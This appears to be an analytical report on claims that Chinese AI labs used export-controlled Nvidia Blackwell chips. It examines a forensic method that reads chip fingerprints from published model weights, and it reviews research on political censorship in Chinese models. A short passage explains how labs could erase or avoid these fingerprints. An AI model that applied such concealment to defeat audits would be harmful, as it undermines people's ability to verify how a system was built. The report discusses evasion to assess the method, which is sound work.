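Most of the many articles about these allegations rely on The Information's sources or on the official who spoke to Reuters. An article that only repeats the original allegation adds no evidence, however reputable the outlet. Even the two original accounts may not be independent, since The Information's sources could have included officials, or both accounts could come from the same intelligence. The February story did add a location and the warning about technical indicators, neither of which is in Bloomberg's summary of the December report. These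 new details are a modest sign of separate knowledge.

### Moonshot, and the difference between smuggling and renting

The main accusation against Moonshot came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In July 2026 he wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios can be held responsible for the claim because he made it under his own name, but readers have not seen the intelligence behind it.

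This claim, too, was stated more firmly as it spread. ChinaTechNews reposted Stan's article under the title *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which omits the attribution to the White House and Kratsios's "likely". A week later, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) again cited the US government for the claim that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

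The law treats buying and renting chips differently. A smuggler who moves a controlled chip to China without the required licence breaks the export rules, however many middlemen are involved. A Chinese customer who rents a chip in Thailand sends it programs and data over the internet and gets the results back. The chip never enters China, and until November 2026 the controls generally did not cover such remote use.

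A Chinese company cannot avoid the rules by buying its own servers and keeping them abroad, because the ban on Blackwell sales applies to Chinese companies as well as to shipments to China. Stan notes that a US government memo reaffirmed this in May.

If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers without a licence, somebody probably broke export rules, wherever the servers were. But if Moonshot was only a customer of a Thai data centre, it may have used the chips there lawfully. Stan's article describes Moonshot's conduct as a breach of export rules without making this distinction.

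The BIS rule of November 2026 covers chip exports as well as rented computing power. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the US. The rule as a whole took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay before the data-centre requirement applies. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

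Moonshot seems to have reacted quickly. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cites two unnamed sources who said the company dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia the same week. If the report is right, Moonshot had been seeking Blackwell computing power abroad, but that is not evidence of smuggling.

The most specific evidence of chips inside China comes from financing documents that Bloomberg obtained and Stan (2026) summarises in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. In August 2026 Moonshot supposedly agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The servers' owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic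 drinks, and had used them and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had not taken part in or approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and the server maker, Super Micro, said it did no business with them.

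A loan file is better evidence than a rumour because a lender has reason to check its collateral. But a borrower could invent a famous customer to get a loan, and the later change to the records could have been either a cover-up or the correction of a false entry. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had an export licence.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before the date of the deal, so even if the documents are accurate, they are not evidence of how it trained that model. At the usual eight chips to a server, the contract covers 256 chips, one-eighth as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot's next model may need many more. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, relayed a report that the company was looking for more chips.

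### The smuggling inquiries of autumn 2026

Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

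The statement does not identify a buyer. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators also raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even if those reports are true, the developers could be renting the chips lawfully.

The best-known estimate of the trade's scale comes from SemiAnalysis, which believes that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. The firm first published the estimate on 12 November, and Nanos and colleagues repeated it the day after the hearing.

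Nanos and colleagues showed part of their reasoning with customs data. China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia appears in China's statistics as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

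Legitimate trade can cause such a gap, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The price is a stronger clue, because units from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is plausible for a server with eight advanced AI chips but far too much for most ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

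SemiAnalysis calls the public statistics "infallible", which is too strong. Average prices cannot distinguish smuggled Blackwells from H200s sold under licence, and customs totals do not identify the lab that received a server. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts from $11 billion of trade also depends on private sources and data it sells to clients. The customs figures support the view that smuggling is large, but readers cannot verify the total.

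The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore chip supplier, in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Evertiq cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips.

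Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when buying servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence. But they concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning.

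On 23 November the US moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. The government can list a company for such a risk without proving a crime, so a listing is weaker evidence than a conviction.

The listing may involve the parent company of one of the five labs. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes one of the listed firms, apparently Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Even if this is correct, it is not evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on diverted chips. The official actions against Megaspeed do not establish that it supplied DeepSeek or Moonshot.

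The US government may also have failed to pursue cases that could have identified the chips' users. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported on 3 December that Commerce Department investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI because Secretary Howard Lutnick and others interfered. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to an extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), and a former official said that cases "died inside Commerce".

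These accounts come from insiders, some unnamed, who may have grievances against Lutnick. If the accounts are right, the absence of charges over chips for DeepSeek or Moonshot is weak evidence that the labs had no such chips. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

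## Identifying the training chips from a model's published weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to look for signs of restricted chips in model weights that anyone can download, without loan files, customs figures or informants. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he found signs of Blackwell chips in six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, the Chinese payments company that makes the Ling models. Officials and unnamed sources had already said that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwells, but had published no technical evidence.

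Many developers do not disclose which chips they train their models on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models it examined.

### How a chip leaves its mark

Before training, engineers fill a model's weights with random numbers. A program calculates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. PyTorch, the software behind most large models, uses a program called Philox to do this on GPUs.

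A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, so the GPU divides the job of filling them in among many threads, which are small tasks that run side by side. Each thread produces its own series of numbers. The threads fill the first stretch of weights with one number from each thread, then move on to the next stretch. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the number of threads depends on the chip. Nvidia's GPUs contain processor cores called streaming multiprocessors, and a large enough job uses 2,048 threads per core.

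Suppose one chip runs three threads, A, B and C, and another runs four, A to D. With the same seed, thread A produces the same series of numbers on both chips, but most of them end up in different places.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

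After the third position, the two rows never agree again. Real chips run far more threads.

| Nvidia chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

By the same logic, the first 270,336 numbers in a block of weights would be identical on all these chips. Only later numbers can distinguish the chips, so the method needs large blocks of weights. Frontier models have many such blocks.

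### Recovering the starting numbers

Training changes most weights but leaves a few almost untouched. A model has a set of weights for each symbol in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve some symbols that never occur in the training text. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* explains that the weights for these symbols keep their starting values almost exactly. Training changes the other weights through many small adjustments, but DePue found that their final values still have a "weak but measurable relationship" to the original ones.

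A weak relationship is enough if there are many weights to compare. Statisticians measure the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for unrelated numbers. For a simple correlation, this is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of weights, so a correlation of 0.05 across a million weights would give 50 sigma.

Other research supports the idea that the starting numbers have lasting effects. *SeedPrints* (2025), a paper on tracing where models come from, showed that untrained models already favour some tokens over others because of their random starting weights, and that these preferences remain measurable throughout training. The preferences are a different kind of trace from the layout DePue looked for, so the paper supports only this part of the method.

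DePue searched through combinations of seeds and thread counts. For each one, a program can generate the starting numbers, put them in order and measure how closely they match the published weights. The right seed with the wrong thread count generates the right numbers but puts most of them in the wrong places. According to Owen, DePue then tested the best combination, unchanged, on weights left out of the search. DePue also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

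### Which models matched Blackwell

Unemployment Labs found that all four labs had moved from Hopper to Blackwell.

| Lab | Last model to match Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
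| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models may come from only five full training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training.

The newest models the method could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, the internet company Tencent, the phone maker Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun all match Hopper. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning clusters of chips designed for AI, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in that model's weights. These results count against the suspicion that the method would find Blackwell in any recent Chinese model.

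The K3 result also fits the account of Michael Kratsios of the White House, who named the GB300 in July. K3 has the 152-core pattern of the GB200 and GB300, while the B200 and B300 would have left a 148-core pattern. Kratsios relied on undisclosed intelligence and DePue on public weights, so DePue's result supports the allegation better than another anonymous source would.

### Could the matches be luck or error?

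A search that tries enough combinations will find some good matches by chance. DePue tried about 6 trillion. For unrelated numbers, the probability that a single combination scores above z sigma falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of N scores should therefore be near the value of z at which N × e^(−z²/2) equals 1. For 6 trillion combinations, that gives

z ≈ √(2 ln N) = √(2 × 29.4) ≈ 7.7 sigma.

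Unemployment Labs estimated that the best score among unrelated combinations would be about 8 sigma. The best match for each of the six models scored at least 49 sigma, and the highest score was 1,385. Even the weakest individual test reached 20. The probability that any of 6 trillion unrelated combinations would score 20 sigma is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. If DePue had undercounted the combinations by a factor of a thousand, the expected best score would rise only to 8.5.

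Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But the calculation assumes that the software works and that wrong combinations score like random noise. A programming mistake or an unnoticed regularity in the weights could also produce a score of hundreds of sigma, so 1,385 sigma is not much more convincing than 49.

Tests on models with known hardware protect better against such mistakes. DePue found 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware, and the method identified it correctly for all of them. One was apparently Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights have the same 152-core pattern as K3's.

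This is a good record, but 24 is a small sample. A method that was wrong 12 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 24 answers right in a row. The answers were also public, so a stricter test would use models whose hardware only the developers knew.

### From the core count to the chip

A core count identifies a group of chips rather than one product. The H100, H800 and H200 all have 132 cores and lay out the starting numbers in the same way. The method therefore cannot distinguish a lawfully bought H800 from a smuggled H100, or settle the rumour that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. DePue lists H800s for DeepSeek-V3 and the early Kimi models based on information from the labs.

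It also means a Hopper result does not rule out that Alibaba or Z.ai used restricted chips. The method cannot distinguish a B200 from a B300 or a GB200 from a GB300 either, but this matters less because Nvidia was never allowed to sell any of them to China.

DePue identified only one other chip that could leave these patterns, AMD's MI300X. Owen reports that it produces the same layouts if an engineer sets it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To tell the two makers apart, DePue used tiny differences in how their chips perform one calculation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he found 377 values for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

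The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue still considers AMD chips very unlikely, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is strong because all four labs would have had to do this and end up with one of Nvidia's two core counts. AMD's chip is also subject to US export restrictions, so using it would not clear the labs of suspicion.

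In principle, a lab could use software to create Blackwell's layout on other hardware, since DePue's search program already has to work out what each layout would look like. But it is hard to see why a Chinese lab would fake evidence against itself.

### From initialisation to training

The pattern shows how the lab created the starting weights, a step called initialisation. Initialisation needs very little computing compared with training, so a lab could do it on a few Blackwell chips and then train the model on other chips. Unemployment Labs therefore state that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the conclusion that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips, but their list of main findings says the six models "read as Blackwell-trained".

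DePue was less cautious on X. *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), an article in the Polish computer magazine PC Format, quotes his claim of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. In one of the article's headings, the magazine calls the evidence merely circumstantial. Tom's Hardware also extended the claim from initialisation to training in its headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

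The inference is still reasonable. A training program usually creates the weights on the chips that will train them, because that is the simplest way to start. The 24 test cases also support this. DePue compared his results with the hardware developers said they had used, and if labs often switched chips after initialisation, some of his answers should have been wrong.

Labs with few Blackwells might have more reason to switch chips than the developers of those 24 models. Hugging Face found that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips, notably Huawei's Ascend series, alongside Nvidia's. ChinaTalk reported that DeepSeek had tried to use Chinese-made chips for V4. DeepSeek may therefore have initialised V4 on Blackwell chips and done part of the training on others. The chips used to initialise V4 were probably also used to train it, but this is not certain.

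The method can also miss Blackwell chips. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added that part later. If it had only continued training the old weights on Blackwell chips, the starting pattern would still have matched Hopper. A Hopper result therefore shows which chips a lab started with, and the lab may have used newer ones afterwards.

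### Location and legality

A B200 produces the same starting numbers whether it is in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia. Unemployment Labs acknowledge that their findings do not establish where the chips were, how the Chinese labs got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules.

The amount of computing does not show where the chips were either. DePue's best estimate for the largest training cluster is at most 3,000 Blackwells. A foreign data centre could easily have supplied that many, since he cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. But smugglers could have supplied them too. If Nanos and colleagues are right that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, all five training runs together would have needed only about 1 per cent of those chips.

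Renting chips abroad was generally lawful when the labs trained these models. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays after Washington tightened the rules in November. These warnings suggest that access to foreign data centres matters a great deal to Chinese companies.

Some coverage used the chip finding to suggest a crime. Barmann (2026), in *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, conceded that the study was not proof but said it raised the possibility that Megaspeed had gained illegal access to Blackwells. The weights contain no information about a supplier, so an investigator trying to connect a model with a breach would also need evidence about a particular cluster, such as an invoice, a lease or a site inspection.

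K3's weights would have the same pattern whether Moonshot trained the model on GB300 servers it had acquired or on ones it rented in Thailand.

### How many chips the training needed

DePue also estimated the size of each cluster, using the same operations formula as in the check on V3's cost. He assumed 35 per cent utilisation and a training time of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

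| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek reported. The match is encouraging, but V3's training lasted just under two months, close to the length DePue assumed, and nobody outside the labs knows how long the newer runs took. If DeepSeek spent five months training V4-Pro, it would have needed about half as many chips as the best estimate.

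The number of training tokens is another source of error. DeepSeek disclosed it for the V4 models, but Emergent reports that DePue had to estimate it for the others. For V4-Flash, the top of the range is 18 times the bottom. According to Owen, DePue says he is not confident in the chip numbers. Those numbers also depend on the assumption that each model was trained on the kind of chip that initialised it.

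DePue valued the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million and all five at more than half a billion dollars. He used a price of about $70,000 per chip, which he worked out from the report on ByteDance's Malaysian order. These are purchase prices, and a lab that rented the chips for three months would have paid much less.

### Replies, replication and hiding the traces

Neither Nvidia nor any of the four labs appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) repeated Nvidia's "far-fetched" remark in November, but Nvidia made that remark in response to The Information's December 2025 story.

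No independent team appears to have published a replication. One should be possible, because the weights are public and the method does not depend on secret records. The hard part is finding the seed and thread count that match a model. Once those are known, another team can generate the starting numbers and test that one combination. Until a team does this with its own software, an undetected mistake in DePue's software remains the main technical risk to the finding.

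If DeepSeek tried to remove signs of American chips from V4, as the official who spoke to Reuters expected, it missed this pattern. Now that the method is public, labs can easily keep the pattern out of new models by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or using software that puts the numbers in the same order on every chip.

A lab could also choose a seed that is too hard to find. PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. That is three million times as many as all the combinations in DePue's search, even before trying different thread counts.

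Hiding the traces in a finished model takes more work. A developer can replace the weights for unused symbols with new random numbers, which should barely affect the model's answers. The faint traces in the other weights are harder to erase, but the developer can reorder many of the model's internal units, which moves the weights without changing what the model calculates. An investigator would then have to reconstruct the old order before looking for a chip's layout.

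*SeedPrints* found that the traces it studied survived changes to a model's weights, but those traces identify the seed a model started from, not the chip it was trained on. Labs cannot alter the copies of V4 and K3 that people have already downloaded, so outsiders can keep testing them. If a lab begins training a model after November 2026, the absence of a Blackwell pattern will be much weaker evidence that the lab did not use Blackwell chips.

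## Testing a model for political censorship

The weights that DePue searched for traces of chips also let outsiders question a model without its developer's filters. Researchers have used the weights, as well as the developers' apps and programming interfaces, to test how Chinese models answer political questions. The published results seem to conflict, with DeepSeek's R1 censoring its answers to nearly every sensitive question in some tests and seldom refusing to answer in others. Much of the difference comes from which version the researchers tested, what they asked and what they counted as censorship.

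### Weights, filters and search results

Censorship can come from the weights. If a developer trains a model on examples of declining a question or repeating the government's position, every downloaded copy will tend to do the same. Censorship can also come from a filter in the hosted service, which checks the user's question or the model's answer and blocks it. Many chatbots also give the model pages from a web search, and if the search engine leaves out banned pages, the answer may be one-sided even when the weights are not censored.

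A tester can separate these causes by asking the same question in several places.

| Where the tester asks | What can affect the answer |
|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the tester's own server | The weights |
| The developer's programming interface | The weights, plus any filters or hidden instructions |
| The official app with search off | The weights, plus the app's filters and instructions |
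| The official app with search on | All of these, plus the search results |

If the downloaded model describes the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but the app refuses to, something in the app is causing the refusal. If both refuse, the model's weights alone could be the cause, although the app may also have a filter. The comparison works only if both use the same version of the model with similar settings.

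Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored even when they ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filters could not have been the cause. When they gave the same prompts to a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it clearly refused only 13. Alibaba's web chatbot, running the same model, was much stricter, although the researchers do not give a rate.

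A filter on a hosted service can badly distort a test of the underlying model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that Moonshot's hosted K3 refused about 70 per cent of harmless, non-political prompts, against 4 per cent for the official weights on another company's servers. Many of the hosted service's answers were empty, which suggests a filter. The filter may not explain the whole gap, because the hosted model had reasoning switched on and the other did not. But a tester who used only Moonshot's service would have greatly overestimated how often the model itself refuses.

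Search can also reduce censorship. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and found no sign of censorship. A model that refuses a direct question may therefore still summarise a web page on the same subject, if the search engine supplies one.

### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The article also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before releasing the service to the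 public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules and can fine a company or shut it down.

Technical standards specify how to test models against these principles. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, reports that a company must submit 2,000 questions covering political content and other risks, such as discrimination. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

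These thresholds encourage companies to train models to give approved answers, because a model that refuses too many questions can fail. But CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so they could choose ones unrelated to sensitive topics.

The rules apply to services offered to the public, so a company could partly comply by using filters. QwQ-32B shows that a lab can release the weights of a model that refuses much less often than the lab's chatbot. But the rules also require companies to use lawful training data and to retrain models that produce banned content, and both requirements affect the weights.

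### Choosing the questions

The questions in a fair test should be chosen independently of the model's answers. Pan and Xu used 145 questions on Chinese politics, with topics taken from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They wrote the questions in June 2023, a year and a half before DeepSeek released R1, so they could not have picked them to make the model look bad.

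Naseh and colleagues, by contrast, kept only prompts that R1 had censored in English, so their collection is useful for studying how R1 censors but not how often. To compare topics, they wrote a separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions on the Great Leap Forward.

The questions must also be ones that an uncensored model would answer. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, because many asked for something dangerous. A tester who gave those prompts only to Chinese models would have mistaken ordinary safety refusals for political censorship.

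Matched controls help with this problem. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the name of the government. One version might concern Guangzhou and Wuhan, another Lyon and Marseille, and a third two invented towns. A model that is just cautious about politics should treat all three alike. The researchers also included non-political requests, such as help organising a charity book drive, to check whether the models objected to organising people for any purpose.

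Testers should also repeat each question, because a model's answers vary. If a model refuses a question half the time, a single attempt will give a refusal rate of 0 or 100 per cent. With 100 attempts, the measured rate will usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations with almost every model. Repeating a question makes its result more precise, but testers need to ask more questions to learn whether the result holds for other topics.

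### How scoring changes the censorship rate

Naseh and colleagues asked R1, "What is the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement?" R1 replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and predicted reunification under the Communist Party. The reply did not mention how the movement began. A program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would count this as an answer, even though a reader checking for official framing or missing facts would consider it censorship.

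Suppose a tester asks this question 100 times. The model refuses 10 times and recites the official position 40 times. Another 20 answers describe the movement but leave out the decades of martial law, 5 include made-up events, and 25 are full and accurate.

| What the tester counts as censorship | Censorship rate |
|---|---|
| Refusals | 10% |
| Refusals and official framing | 50% |
| Refusals, official framing and omissions | 70% |
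| All of these and falsehoods | 75% |

All four rates correctly describe the same answers, so a good report gives the categories separately. The choice of rate matters just as much with real data. In the collection of 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, only 2.7 per cent of the responses were refusals. The other 97.3 per cent were stock statements praising China or its policies, which a count of refusals would have missed.

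Omissions are harder to detect because the scorer has to know what is missing. With R1, researchers can compare the answer with the reasoning the model writes first. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method and found that R1 rarely refused outright but often dropped or reworded sensitive material between its reasoning and its answer. The pattern was strongest for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or mobilising people. The method cannot detect an omission when R1 skips its reasoning, as it did for nearly all the responses that Naseh and colleagues counted as censored.

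Testers need a reference answer to identify falsehoods. Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That could be a deliberate substitution or an ordinary error by a model whose training data contained little about Liu.

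Automatic scoring adds errors. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a peer-reviewed paper, used a program that was 91 per cent accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from other text. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between models, but a measured censorship rate of 5 per cent could consist entirely of scoring mistakes.

### Results for DeepSeek

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using questions in Chinese. The Chinese models refused far more often.

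| Model | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 3% |

About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored for accuracy. The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. Models refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but their country of origin mattered more than the language.

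Pan and Xu questioned the models through programming interfaces, so filters may have contributed to the refusal rates. They warn that their comparison does not prove regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai, refused least. It came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but its university origins could also account for the difference.

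In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1 alongside GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It gave the models a dataset of "politically sensitive questions", as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes them, and measured how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives rather than how often they refused to answer. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models.

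This result agrees in direction with the academic studies. But the ratio alone does not show how common the problem is, because "four times as many" could mean 40 per cent against 10 or 4 per cent against 1. The American government also had an interest in the result. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

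### Kimi, GLM and Qwen

CAISI gave more detail when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. For each question it had a list of CCP talking points, and it calculated the average percentage of them that the model's answers agreed with. CAISI reported a score of about 26 per cent in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, which was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. K2 Thinking scored 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic.

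An answer's score is the share of the question's talking points that it agrees with, so an answer that agrees with one of four scores 25 per cent. A score of 26 per cent therefore does not mean that the model censored 26 per cent of the questions. CAISI warns against comparing the new scores with those in its first DeepSeek report because it had added questions and talking points since September.

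Other tests found different effects of language. *R1dacted* translated its 10,030 prompts and found that R1 still censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots produced almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The chatbots may have had filters that worked in every language, whereas a model's weights can behave differently depending on the language of the training examples. The models themselves may also differ.

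CEIAS independently tested Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in April 2026. It asked 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. The questions ranged from food to political opposition, and most did not mention China. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 based on how far the answer replaced material about the country with material about China. A score of 2 or more meant that material about China had displaced much of the answer.

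| Model | Scores of 2 or 3 in English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These rates are for the ten most affected topics. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the answer soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Even questions about food in Taiwan could produce a political statement. GLM-5 gave heavily censored answers to half of the Taiwan questions and Qwen 3.5 to 97.5 per cent, although it had one of the better records on other countries.

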